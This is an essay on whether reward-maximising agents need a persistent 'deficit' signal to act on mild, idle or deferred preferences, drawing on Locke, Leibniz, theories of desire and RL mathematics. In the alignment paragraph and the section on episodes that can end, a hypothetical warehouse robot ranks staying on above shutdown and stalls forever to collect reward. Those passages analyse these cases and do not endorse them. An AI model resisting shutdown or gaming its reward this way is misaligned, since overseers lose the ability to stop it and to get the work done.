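# Whether reward-maximising agents need a standing deficit signal to act on weak preferences

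## What it would mean to need a deficit signal

A standing deficit signal is an internal variable that stays raised while some outcome is missing and makes pursuit of that outcome more likely. Hunger, for example, sets in when the body runs short of food and pushes the animal towards food until it eats. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists built their theories of motivation around such states. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from numerical rewards, works without such a signal in its basic form. The program estimates how much reward each available action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate, however small the margin.

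The two approaches lead to different expectations about an agent that wants nothing badly. *Appetite, Aversion, and Conflict*, a chapter in the textbook The Structure of Learning, describes the conventional theory, under which an animal with every appetite satisfied would become completely inactive and probably fall asleep, unless pain or the threat of it intervened. *Preference*, a section of Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, gives an agent only one reason to choose one action over another, which is that the preferred action leads to more desirable outcomes. Under that rule, a contented agent still acts on a slight preference. Which expectation fits an artificial agent depends a good deal on how one interprets "weak", "deficit" and "need".

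### A robot in a warehouse

For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward of 10 for each step it spends on deliveries, 1 for each step of tidying, and nothing for standing still. Two routes of equal length lead to the loading dock, and the robot earns 0.1 more per trip on the east route than on the west, so it slightly prefers east. It also has until the end of the week to replace an out-of-date shelf label, for a single reward when the job is done.

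These payments are *rewards*. A reward is a number that an agent receives after each step, and training or planning is used to make the total as large as possible. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward that the agent expects from it, which can differ from the immediate reward. Driving to the charging station earns the robot nothing, but when its battery is nearly flat the trip has a high value, because the robot can't make deliveries if it runs out of power. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The robot's policy might be to deliver while orders are waiting, to take the east route, and to tidy when there are no orders.

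Most formulations also include a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a delivery step is worth 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Endless deliveries add up to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and endless tidying adds up to 10. If the robot tidies for one step and then returns to deliveries, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, which is 9 less than from deliveries alone. The robot therefore does not tidy while orders keep coming, and the calculation is the same on the thousandth step as on the first.

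All this describes a *reward-maximising agent*, an idealised agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. A program trained with rewards may instead learn habits that earned reward during training, without calculating expected totals, so a result about the ideal agent may not hold for the trained one.

### Weak in what way?

Economists and logicians use "weak preference" in a different sense, in which an agent weakly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B, so the agent may be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a formal version that treats weak preference as the basic relation and defines A as strictly better than B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. In that sense the robot weakly prefers deliveries to tidying, even though its margin of 9 is not small. The weak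 preferences discussed here are all strict, and are weak because they are mild, idle or deferred.

The preference for the east route is mild, meaning the options differ only slightly in value. The preference for tidying over standing still is idle while orders keep coming, because the robot has the ranking but no occasion to act on it. The preference for a new label is deferred, meaning it is one to act on later, at a certain time or when some cue appears.

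An idle preference is still a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of lottery outcomes, which people rank even though nobody gets to choose among them. An idle preference can also be strong. Burdman argues in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that a desire can be strong or weak in several separate respects: how intensely a person feels it, how highly they value its object, how much it moves them to act, how long it persists and how often it comes back. One of his cases is a person who very much wants a war to stop but firmly believes that nothing they do will make a difference. They keep thinking about the war, and news about it captures their attention, but they do not act. Another is his own wish to see his daughter again, which he counts among his strongest but which stays in the background while he writes because he is confident that he will see her.

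Burdman writes about people, but the separation also applies to robots, even if they have no feelings to measure. It applies because the size of a reward, the opportunity to earn it and when it is due can vary independently.

Discounting tends to hide this. Suppose fitting the new label gives a reward of 50, but the robot cannot fit it for another 40 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of that reward is about 0.74, less than a single step of tidying. The deferred preference therefore looks mild until the robot can fit the label, when doing so is worth five delivery steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a human parallel, in which someone is readier to act for a child's welfare when the benefit comes now than when it comes in a month. It would be strange to conclude that they care less about the child when the benefit is a month away.

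### What counts as a deficit

Writers on motivation have long used several concepts that sound like "lack". The review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) treats set points, hydraulic drives, drive reduction and incentive motivation as separate concepts. For an artificial agent, it helps to separate five things and ask whether each one *stands*, meaning that it persists while the outcome is missing.

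| What people call a deficit | In the robot | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| A lower value for one option than for another | The west route is worth 0.1 less than the east route | No; it is a comparison between options at the moment of choice |
| A distance from a set point, the level at which a regulated quantity is to stay | The battery is at 40% and the set point is 80% | Yes, until the robot recharges |
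| A running record of how far a goal has suffered neglect | A counter goes up by one for each step without tidying | Yes, and it grows |
| A cue that brings a goal back to attention | The camera picks up the old label as the robot drives past | No; it lasts as long as the occasion does |
| An unpleasant feeling of absence | Whatever it would be, if anything, for the robot to mind the mess | Sometimes |

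The value of replacing the label is not a standing deficit signal, because the robot can work it out whenever it has to choose, from the fact that the label is old, without storing the result in between. It does closely resemble one, since it is positive while the label is out of date, zero afterwards, and makes replacement more likely. If the fact that the label is old exists only on the shelf, nothing persists inside the robot. If the robot keeps a list of unfinished jobs, the entry persists as the smallest possible running record, with two settings, done and not done. Agents with deferred preferences often need a deficit signal if such an entry counts as one, but have much less need for one if the term is reserved for something whose influence grows the longer it goes unanswered. The definition at the head of this section includes the entry, provided that the policy uses it.

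A distance from a set point and a record of neglect can both persist, but the distance depends only on the present level. A battery at 40% is 40 points short of an 80% set point whether it got there a minute ago or has been there since the morning. Theorists call an agent's overall distance, across all the quantities it regulates, its *drive*. A record of neglect depends on history. Suppose the designers multiply the reward for tidying by a weight that starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for every step without tidying. After 90 such steps, a step of tidying counts for as much as a step of delivering, and after 91 it counts for more. A weight that grows while a goal falls short of its target, and shrinks when the agent exceeds the target, is called a *multiplier*.

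*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a maintenance goal as a condition that must hold in every state the agent passes through. A set point suits that kind of goal. The robot's goal for the label is an achievement goal, which only has to be true at the end, and it is hard to see what level the robot would be regulating.

Cues are easy to confuse with deficits because both often prompt action. Burdman lists several things that can trigger an episode of craving, including an enticing smell, the sight of the thing itself, deliberately imagining it, and a physiological deficit, as in ordinary hunger. So a smell can bring on the desire by itself. A cue does need a lasting link to work on, so the robot must have stored the connection between old labels and replacing them. But that connection is the same when every label in the building is up to date, so it does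 not indicate that anything is missing.

Philosophers call a lasting disposition of this general kind a standing desire, which is easy to confuse with a standing deficit signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a standing desire as one that plays no role in the mind at the moment. For example, Ben may want new skates for two or three months but hardly think of them for most of that time. A standing deficit signal is active for as long as it lasts. The battery reading affects the robot's choices at every step until the robot recharges.

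The feeling of absence does not follow actual absence very closely. Burdman cites a 1998 experiment in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they were led to expect a cigarette soon, so a change of belief was enough to change the feeling. The view that action depends on such a feeling goes back at least to John Locke, who held that uneasiness moves the will. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes an account that defines a desire by its role of combining with belief to produce action, without reference to any particular feeling.

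### What counts as needing one

The claim that agents need a deficit signal could mean that no agent can act without one, or only that agents of a given design cannot. It could also mean that agents can act without the signal but do better with it.

These claims call for different evidence. One counterexample is enough to refute the universal claim, and it can be a hypothetical robot, as long as the robot is coherent. Settling a claim about a design requires examining that design, including where its motivation comes from. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, contrasts two possible sources. The claim that agents do better needs to be tested by experiment. Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) studied artificial agents that learn from reward while they look after simulated bodily needs. They found that the way an agent's motivational state altered its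 processing of reward strongly influenced how adaptive its behaviour was and how stable its physiology remained. This is a reason to build such a state into an agent that has to keep itself going, but it does not show that an agent without one would fail to act.

The old psychological view mixes these readings. It is worded as a universal claim that all active behaviour requires an internal motive force, but its evidence came from animals and could at most have shown how animals work. Even as a claim about animals, it did not hold up well. The psychologist Clark Hull supposed that Drive, a form of motivation caused by need, energised behaviour in general. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Summary*, from the companion site to a textbook on learning, hunger and thirst instead select or strengthen the particular behaviour systems that deal with them.

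Five senses of "deficit" and three readings of "need" make fifteen possible claims, and the truth of each may depend on whether the preference is mild, idle or deferred. Some are trivially true. An agent that chooses by value has a preference to act on only if one option has a lower value than another. In that sense every reward maximiser needs a "deficit", but this does not show that it needs a standing signal. Other claims look doubtful, such as the claim that no agent could take the east route without feeling bad about the west one. The hard cases are mostly about design. If the robot's policy responds only to what its camera currently shows, the robot will behave the same way at the loading dock whether or not the label three aisles away is still out of date. A memory would solve this problem, but it would also give the robot a standing internal state.

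Which of these claims are true matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. AI systems do not get hungry, and some writers hold that machines have no needs at all. If action required a drive or a felt lack, such systems could be expected to stay passive outside the tasks people set them, and their weak preferences would matter little. If a small difference in value is enough to produce action, the absence of hunger or longing is not much reassurance. The warehouse robot gets no reward while it is switched off, so in the middle of a busy shift it ranks staying on above a shutdown. Whether it acted on that ranking would then depend on which actions were open to it and how many deliveries it would lose by taking them, and the fact that it does not mind being shut down would make no difference.

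## Whether desire requires a feeling of lack

John Locke traced action to a feeling of lack, whereas the drive theories of the twentieth century traced it to bodily states that may or may not come with a feeling. In *Of Modes of Pleasure and Pain*, a chapter of his Essay, Locke defined desire as the uneasiness a person feels at the absence of something they would enjoy. He called uneasiness the chief spur to human action, and perhaps the only one. He thought that someone who is content without a good thing has no desire for it and will not try to get it.

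Locke also recognised *velleity*, the lowest degree of desire, a faint wish that leads to no serious effort. For example, someone might agree that it would be nice to speak Italian but never open a grammar book. Velleity is close to a mild preference, but Locke describes it inconsistently. In a single sentence he ties it to an absence that causes no pain and to an absence that causes very little. On his theory, there is no motive without uneasiness. But if there is a little uneasiness, it is unclear why a small motive shouldn't produce a small action when nothing stands in its way. The warehouse robot's slight preference for the east route is a case of this sort, since nothing opposes it.

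### Why Locke came to this view

In the first edition of the Essay (1689), Locke held that the will follows whatever appears to be the greater good. In the second edition (1694), he held instead that uneasiness determines the will, using the word for both bodily pain and disquiet of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* connects this change with a 1692 letter from his friend William Molyneux, who complained that the earlier theory turned every sin into a mistake of the understanding, so that people would be damned for knowing no better.

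In *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will*, Glauser describes uneasiness, in Locke's account, as an intermediate link in a causal chain from the idea of a good to a volition, the mental act by which a person sets themselves to do something. When several uneasinesses compete, the one that prevails is usually the most pressing one that the person thinks they can remove. Glauser also agrees with Jonathan Bennett's complaint that Locke never settles whether uneasiness is the desire, causes it or results from it. This matters here because if the feeling only results from the desire, something else may be moving the person and the discomfort is a by-product.

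Most of the evidence that desire requires a feeling of lack comes from examples of familiar kinds of people. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, Locke describes a poor man who accepts that plenty is better than poverty but does nothing about it because poverty doesn't bother him. A drunkard sees his health and money going and resolves between bouts to stop, but returns to the tavern when he starts to miss his companions. Many people think the joys of heaven probable but take no step towards them. All of them recognise a greater good but fail to pursue it, Locke argues, because its absence doesn't make them uneasy enough.

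### The argument from presence

Locke also had a more abstract argument, which would apply to any agent at all if it worked. It can be set out like this:

Premise 1: Whatever moves an agent to act now must be present now.

Premise 2: An absent good is not present.

Premise 3: Uneasiness at its absence is present.

Premise 4: Nothing else that is present could move the agent.

Conclusion: It is uneasiness that moves the agent.

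Locke runs the last two premises together when he writes that uneasiness "alone is present".

Premise 1 is hard to deny if "moves" means "causes". An up-to-date shelf label that won't exist until next week can't turn the robot's wheels now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes another reading, on which a thing determines the will by being its goal, and a goal need not exist yet. But Locke constantly writes of uneasiness pushing, driving and spurring people, so he probably intended the causal reading. Premise 2 is close to true by definition.

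Premise 3 holds only some of the time, as Locke agreed. He thought every pain brings a desire to be rid of it, but that people can contemplate many absent goods without any pain. Otherwise they would be infinitely miserable, because there is always more happiness they do not have. So the argument can't establish that uneasiness is present whenever somebody acts.

The main problem is premise 4. When a thirsty walker remembers a pub, her memory is as present as her thirst. Likewise, a reinforcement learner's value estimate exists now, although the reward it estimates is in the future. Locke anticipated this reply. He granted that the idea of a good can be present in the mind, but held that it remains an object of idle speculation until it raises desire, and with it uneasiness. That may be true of people, but because the idea and the uneasiness are both present, presence can't explain why only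 the uneasiness has the power to move us. Locke has to support that claim with examples such as the drunkard.

Those cases are weaker than they look. The poor man may think wealth better than poverty, but not by enough to justify years of work. Locke argued that if the greater good moved the will, the infinite good of heaven would hold it permanently, even if heaven were only possible. This follows for an agent that gives distant joys full weight. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a joy of 1,000 per step that begins 200 steps from now and never ends has a present value of about 0.000007. An agent that discounted this steeply would neglect heaven for a task as minor as tidying a shelf, whatever it felt.

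Locke also argued that any uneasiness spoils happiness, so people must remove it before they can enjoy anything else. At most this explains why discomfort takes priority, but not why an agent with no discomfort would do nothing. He says that good as such has no room to reach the will while any uneasiness remains, which leaves open what would happen if none did.

The Essay contains a counterexample to the universal claim. Locke says there is reason to think that superior beings who enjoy perfect happiness choose the good more steadily than people do. Since he holds that even a little pain is inconsistent with happiness, these beings must choose without uneasiness. The counterexample works even if no such beings exist, as long as the idea of them is coherent, and Locke evidently thought it was. His claim is better read as a claim about humans. He says that God gave people hunger and thirst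 to suit "our constitution and frame", and infers that the bare contemplation of good ends would not have been enough to make them act.

Locke allows an exception even for humans. A person needs uneasiness to change what they are doing, but present satisfaction is enough to make them continue. Glauser takes this to be the only case in which a volition doesn't come from uneasiness. Locke is not entirely consistent about this, since he later writes that someone enjoying themselves continues because they desire to and fear losing the enjoyment.

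Some early readers thought Locke had overreached. Isaac Watts took Locke's own reasoning to imply that the view and desire of good immediately moves the will. He also cited a critic named Lee, who thought uneasiness explained animal and vicious acts better than virtuous ones.

### Leibniz's spurs

In *New Essays on Human Understanding* (1704; modern English version by Bennett, 2005), Leibniz kept much of Locke's mechanism for desire but removed most of the pain from it. He thought a desire involves only a disposition to suffering, or a kind of preparation for it. For example, a slight disturbance of the stomach gives a person an appetite, which becomes hunger when the disturbance is strong enough to cause discomfort.

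A disturbance too weak to notice still pushes a person to act. Leibniz calls such pushes semi-sufferings, which would hurt if they were amplified. They don't count as suffering, because in his view suffering has to be noticeable. He thought this arrangement was merciful, because people who felt every push distinctly would be miserable whenever they looked forward to something good.

On this account, mild preferences constantly influence what we do. A walker who turns left at the end of a lane may feel indifferent, but small impressions from the body and its surroundings have made left slightly more comfortable than right. Leibniz also understands velleity differently. Locke had described a man with gout who wants the pain gone but won't treat it because he fears driving the disease into a more vital organ. For Leibniz, this man has a real inclination that a stronger one outweighs, so he would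 act if the fear went away.

Locke and Leibniz also disagree about how motives combine. Locke held that the most pressing uneasiness ordinarily determines what a person does. Leibniz replied that several weaker ones acting together can outweigh it. For example, two motives of strength 3 together outweigh an opposing motive of strength 5. Roinila (2013), in *Locke and Leibniz on the Balance of Reasons*, contrasts Locke's pair of scales with Leibniz's model, which is more like adding forces in mechanics. On Leibniz's view, a weak preference can affect what someone does without ever being their strongest motive.

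Leibniz explained the drunkard differently. He held that people often think about health, virtue or God in *blind thoughts*, using the words without bringing to mind what they stand for, much as someone using algebra to do geometry can ignore the figures. The taste of wine is vivid to the drunkard, while health is only a word to him. Leibniz also suspected that many people secretly doubt heaven, or have forgotten the reasons that once convinced them. If he is right, these goods fail to move people because people represent them badly, and the failure does not show that representations are powerless. Locke could answer that dwelling on a good moves a person by making them uneasy without it. Both accounts predict that vivid thoughts move people more than faint ones, so the drunkard's case doesn't show which is right.

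Leibniz's agent still has a deficit signal. Leibniz compares the body to a clock, whose balance is called *Unruhe* in German, a word that also means disquiet. Any small change upsets the body's balance, and its parts then strain to return to the best state they can. This imbalance is a distance from a set point, and it can persist whether or not the person feels it. But not every spur to action fits this description. Whatever makes the walker turn left need not outlast the turn, and it's not obvious that it registers anything as missing. It looks more like a comparison between two options.

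Another worry is that spurs too small to notice can be invoked to explain any choice after the fact, so the choice itself is poor evidence for them. Leibniz's deeper ground for them is his principle that nothing happens without a reason, from which he concludes that nobody can be perfectly balanced between turning left and turning right. But the principle only guarantees that the turn has some cause, which could be a slight difference in expected reward rather than a slight suffering.

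### Modern theories of desire

Much of the later dispute is about what a desire is, though it can easily be mistaken for a dispute about what makes agents act. If desire is uneasiness, as Locke defined it, then nobody desires anything without a feeling, but this leaves open whether they can act without desiring. A useful test is a mild, unfelt desire, such as the slight preference for a window seat that a passenger has while thinking about something else.

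In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies calls the motivational theory the mainstream view. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways you believe will make it more likely. The passenger who takes the window seat whenever doing so requires no sacrifice therefore desires it, even if they feel nothing. The robot also desires its east route, provided it has beliefs. Some versions add feelings to the definition, but the pure version requires only the disposition.

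Warren Quinn thought that merely being disposed to act does not give a person a reason to act. He imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies assumes that a desire for something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it, and concludes that the man has no such desire. Someone who rejects this assumption can say that the man has an odd desire. On either view, the man still turns on the radios, so the example supports the view that an agent can act without a feeling of lack.

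Smithies prefers a hedonic theory, on which a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure in imagining that something is so, or displeasure in imagining that it is not. The passenger desires the window seat if picturing it would please them a little. They do not have to picture it now, so the theory allows for desires that are mild and unfelt. But the passenger must be capable of feeling them, so a robot with no feelings would have no desires, even if it reliably drove east.

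Even this theory does not require a feeling of lack, because pleasure in the thought of something is enough. Smithies discusses Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who enjoys imagining that Demetrius loves her and is pained that he does not. Her enjoyment is separate from her pain and would count as desire without it. He also imagines Barbara, who is watching a game in a bar but is completely numb from depression. She wants to keep watching, hoping she will begin to enjoy it, and asks the bartender to leave it on. Smithies says she still has the disposition to feel pleased or displeased, but the depression blocks it. If the case is coherent, Barbara acts on a desire while feeling neither pleasure nor uneasiness, which Locke's account doesn't allow.

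Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder locate desire in the brain's system for learning from reward. By "reward" they mean anything whose arrival triggers a particular kind of learning, as a smile from a dance partner might, not a number assigned by a designer. According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the system predicts how much reward is coming, computes how much has arrived, and subtracts the predicted amount from the actual amount. A positive result raises the value the system assigns to whatever beat expectations, and a negative result lowers the value of whatever fell short.

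In Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, desiring the smile means having a brain organised so that perceiving the smile would help produce such a learning signal. This definition doesn't mention feelings, and a person can meet it while asleep. Pober compares the state to a light bulb connected to a switch, which stays connected when the light is off. A mild desire would presumably contribute only a little to the signal.

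The negative learning signal fades while the outcome is still absent, so it is not a standing deficit signal. Suppose the system expects a reward of 1, keeps receiving nothing, and halves its expectation each time. The signal is −1 at first, then −0.5, then −0.25. The organisation that makes up the desire lasts, but it is also there after the outcome arrives, so it doesn't track absence either.

Pober wants to identify desires with the system's predictions of reward rather than with its responses when a reward arrives. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted at the thought. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that Marge desired frog legs all along, since her brain was ready to treat the taste as a reward. On the revised theory, the desire would begin when her reward system came to expect something good, which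 better explains why she reaches for the plate. The original theory also seems to imply that the robot would lose its desires if its designers switched off all learning at the end of training, even though it would go on driving east exactly as before. On the revised theory it could keep them, because its predictions of reward could survive the change.

### The Weather Watchers

The philosopher Galen Strawson devised a case of desire without any action. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but no capacity for behaviour of any kind. Strawson stipulates that they are not even disposed to act, unlike paralysed creatures who would act if they could.

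If the motivational theory is right, creatures with no behaviour cannot want sunshine. On Smithies's theory they can, because it is enough that they enjoy imagining it. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, it depends on whether seeing sunshine would produce a learning signal, which it could do even with no behaviour to reinforce.

A defender of the motivational theory can reply that these pleasant and unpleasant feelings are not desires unless they help cause action. Smithies answers that they would still give the Watchers reasons. If the Watchers came to believe that prayer brings sunshine, they would have a reason to try praying, although they would not be moved to do it. This answer will persuade only those who already accept that feelings can supply reasons without motives. It is also unclear what would make a feeling one of displeasure in a creature that has no tendency to avoid it.

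The case counts against Locke because a Watcher could feel the lack of sunshine all day and never do anything about it, so a feeling of lack is not sufficient for action. Smithies adapts David Lewis's example of a madman who feels pain as other people do but is wired to prolong it, and so holds his hand over a flame. If such a madman is possible, uneasiness doesn't even determine whether a creature will try to end the feeling or prolong it, and something has to connect the feeling to behaviour that removes it. This raises the question of whether a state with no feeling could produce the same behaviour if it were connected in the same way.

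The Watchers do not show that it could, since they never act. They are also a poor model of an idle preference, because no change in the weather would get them to do anything, whereas the robot would start tidying as soon as the orders stopped.

### Motivation without craving

Writers on suffering continue a version of Locke's dispute. In *Craving, Suffering, and Predictive Processing* (2020), Kaj Sotala drew on Buddhist ideas to distinguish craving from other kinds of motivation. Craving is an urge to hold on to pleasant experience or to get away from unpleasant experience. Sotala claims that people can also act without it. For example, someone might close a window because a warmer room would be better, without minding the cold.

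A reader replied under the post that mild preferences differ from cravings only in degree, which would mean that the person who closes the window has a very small craving. Introspection probably cannot settle this, because someone who reports acting without craving may have had none, or may have had one too faint to notice. Leibniz's semi-sufferings would produce the same report. Even so, the reply is not enough to support Locke, because if the person still closes the window when the craving is too faint to feel, the action did not depend on a feeling of lack.

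Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) also gives craving a central place, but it is a view about which experiences are good. Gloor holds that an experience free of any craving for change leaves nothing to improve, so calm contentment is no worse than intense pleasure. He allows that people also act on goals they have thought about, so unlike Locke, he does not conclude that a contented person has no motive to do anything. Someone might leave a perfectly comfortable chair to keep a promise, for example.

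In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce proposed redesigning sentient life so that gradients of well-being would replace suffering as motivation. Suppose a creature's well-being ranges from 60 to 80, on a scale where anything below zero is unpleasant. When it runs short of food, its well-being drops from 70 to 65 and stays there until it eats. The creature never suffers, but it has a standing deficit signal, because the drop lasts as long as the shortage and makes eating more likely. Leibniz similarly thought that happiness consists in continual progress towards greater goods, not in having everything already.

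Locke accepted that people can be content while knowing that greater happiness is available. So he could agree that the creature is content at 65, and would then expect it to stay there. But whether it stays depends on how its choices respond to the difference between 65 and 70. If it is built to pick the option it expects to bring more well-being, it will go and eat, and it would do so just as readily if its scale ran from 160 to 180.

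## How a reward maximiser acts on a small difference in value

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers shrink its preference for the east route, so that a trip is worth 1.01 by the east and 1.00 by the west. An exact maximiser takes the route with the larger value, so the robot goes east on every trip. It would do the same if the west route were worth 1.0099, or nothing. As long as the east route is worth more, the size of the gap doesn't affect how often the robot chooses it or how promptly it sets off. If the two values are exactly equal, maximising doesn't determine which route it takes.

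These numbers are *action values*, the values of taking each route now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The robot may store them, but they are the same whether it last went east or west, so they don't indicate that anything is missing.

### Why no level of reward marks a lack

A sceptic might suspect that the lack is hidden in the numbers. Perhaps a low or negative reward amounts to being in want, and the agent acts to get out of that state. For a task that never ends, a short proof rules this out. The total discounted reward from a policy is

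r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … to the total, which comes to c / (1 − γ). That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so every policy's total moves by the same distance and the best policy stays the best. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies every total by k, which also preserves their order. If outcomes are uncertain, the same reasoning applies to expected totals.

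For example, the designers could subtract 20 from all of the robot's rewards, so that a step of delivering earns −10, a step of tidying −19 and a step of standing still −20. At a discount factor of 0.9, endless deliveries were worth 100 before the change, and one step of tidying followed by endless deliveries was worth 91. They are now worth −100 and −109. The difference is still 9, and the robot behaves as before, although every reward is now negative.

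*Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the result for shifts in terms of *advantages*. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state the agent is in, which measures how much better the action is than what the agent would ordinarily do there. Adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c, so the advantages don't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that multiplying every reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policies unchanged.

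Even a reward that tracks absence can leave behaviour unchanged. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied a bonus called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and on every step the agent receives the discount factor γ times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem that such a bonus never changes which policies are best in a continuing discounted task.

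Suppose the potential is −1 while the shelf label is out of date and 0 once the robot has replaced it. The robot then gets a bonus of 0.1 on every step that leaves the old label in place, 1 on the step when it fits the new one, and nothing after that. If it replaces the label immediately, the total discounted bonus is 1. If it never does, the total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), which is also 1, and replacing the label at any later step gives the same total. So the bonus gives the robot no extra reason to replace the label, even though it depends at every step on whether the label is out of date.

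### When the agent can stop

The proof about constants assumes that the task never ends. If an episode ends after T steps, adding c to every reward adds c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) to the total, which depends on T. An agent that can choose when to stop may therefore change its behaviour. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the problem for shaping bonuses in general comes from a leftover term for the final state, which vanishes only when the episode never ends.

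Suppose the robot can shut itself down permanently and receive no further reward. With its original rewards, deliveries are worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0, so it keeps working. If the designers subtract 20 from every reward, deliveries are worth −100 and it shuts down at once. Adding a constant can also make an agent delay. A robot that gets −1 per step until it clears the last order will hurry, but if the designers add 2 to every reward, it gets 1 for each step of delay and maximises its total reward by never finishing.

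Zero matters in these cases because it is the agent's reward once the episode is over. But it only affects the comparison between continuing and stopping, and doesn't mark any particular outcome as missing. If the designers also subtracted 20 from the robot's reward for every step after a shutdown, it would go back to making deliveries. The two routes keep their ranking throughout because they take the same time.

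### Why prediction error is not a deficit

Many reinforcement learners acquire their values from a signal that looks more like a lack. This is the *reward prediction error*, a version of the learning signal in Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

As before, the agent raises its estimate after a positive error and lowers it after a negative one.

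Suppose the robot is on its way to replace the label and will earn 50 on its third step. Once it has learned the route, the values of the three states along the way are 40.5, 45 and 50. On the first step the error is 0 + 0.9 × 45 − 40.5 = 0. On the second it is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 45 = 0, and on the third it is 50 + 0 − 50 = 0. The error is zero at every step, even though the label is out of date for the whole trip.

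Suppose that a fallen pallet permanently blocks the aisle after the first step. When the robot finds out, it gets an error of −45. From then on it expects no reward from the label, so the error returns to zero even though the old label is still there. The error therefore reflects a change in what the agent expects, not the absence of the new label.

A preference persists after prediction errors stop. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes pictures a learner as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits those desires whenever reward differs from prediction. Once the agent predicts its rewards accurately, the demon stops editing and the desires remain. Likewise, the value of 1.01 still makes the robot go east long after its last prediction error.

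### Where random choice hides a mild preference

All this assumes an agent that always picks the highest value. Many learners choose partly at random, so that they go on trying options they might have misjudged. A common rule is *softmax*, which makes an option's probability proportional to e^(value / temperature), where the temperature is a number that sets how random the choice is. With two options, the better one has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature)). For the robot's gap of 0.01, this gives:

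| Temperature | Share of trips by the east route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the robot goes east about 525 times in 1,000 trips. An observer would need to see about 1,500 trips before a lead of that size was statistically significant by the usual test. The preference affects what the robot does, but it is almost impossible to detect from a single trip.

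Adding a constant to both values still makes no difference, because it cancels out of the formula, but scaling them does. If the designers multiply every reward by 100, the gap becomes 1, and at a temperature of 0.1 the robot goes east 99.995% of the time. A softmax agent's choices therefore depend on how large the gap is relative to the temperature, and not on where zero is set.

Other kinds of randomness do not affect weak preferences more than strong ones. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, an agent takes the option it estimates to be best except in a small fraction of cases, when it picks at random. If that fraction is 10%, the robot goes east on 95% of its trips whether the difference in value is 0.01 or 10.

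A standing deficit signal could make a softmax robot act on its mild preference more reliably, for instance by raising the value of the east route every time the robot went west. But lowering the temperature would work just as well, because it makes the robot's choices more sensitive to small differences in value, and it wouldn't require any record of what the robot had missed.

### When errors are larger than the gap

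An agent also needs accurate value estimates. The difference in value between the best option and the next best is called the *action gap*. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) shows that with two options, an agent that takes the one with the higher estimate always chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than half the gap. For the robot, half the gap is 0.005. If it underestimates the east route by 0.004 and overestimates the west by the same amount, it compares 1.006 with 1.004 and still goes east. With errors of 0.006, it compares 1.004 with 1.006 and goes west on every trip until it corrects the estimates. A softmax robot with the same estimates would go east on slightly fewer than half of its trips.

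Farahmand's main point was that choosing the wrong action loses little reward when the gap between the actions' values is tiny. His slides caption a large gap "Easy choice!" and a small one "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!" This explains why agents often perform almost perfectly while their estimates are still poor. In one example, a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, the agent's loss of reward shrank nearly twice as fast as its estimation error, on a logarithmic scale. At those rates, by the time the error had fallen to 8% of its starting size, the loss would be below 1% of its own.

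When two options differ only slightly in value, choosing the worse one loses the agent little total reward, but it is still a failure to act on a mild preference. It may also seriously harm someone else, if the reward gives little weight to something that matters a great deal to them.

In an example from *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015), an agent repeatedly chooses between eating cake for a reward of 1 and abstaining for no reward. Each time it eats, it has a 50% chance of falling permanently into a bad state. This risk lowers its expected future reward by slightly more than 1, say 1 + ε, so abstaining is better, but only by ε. An estimate that is off by ε can lead the agent to eat every time, which is the worst policy available.

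The gap is so small partly because of how the agent calculates it. The standard value of eating cake assumes that the agent eats once and then abstains for ever. Bellemare and colleagues changed the calculation so that if the agent ends up in the same state, it repeats the same action. At a discount factor of 0.9, this widens the gap from ε to about 1.8ε, and abstaining is still best.

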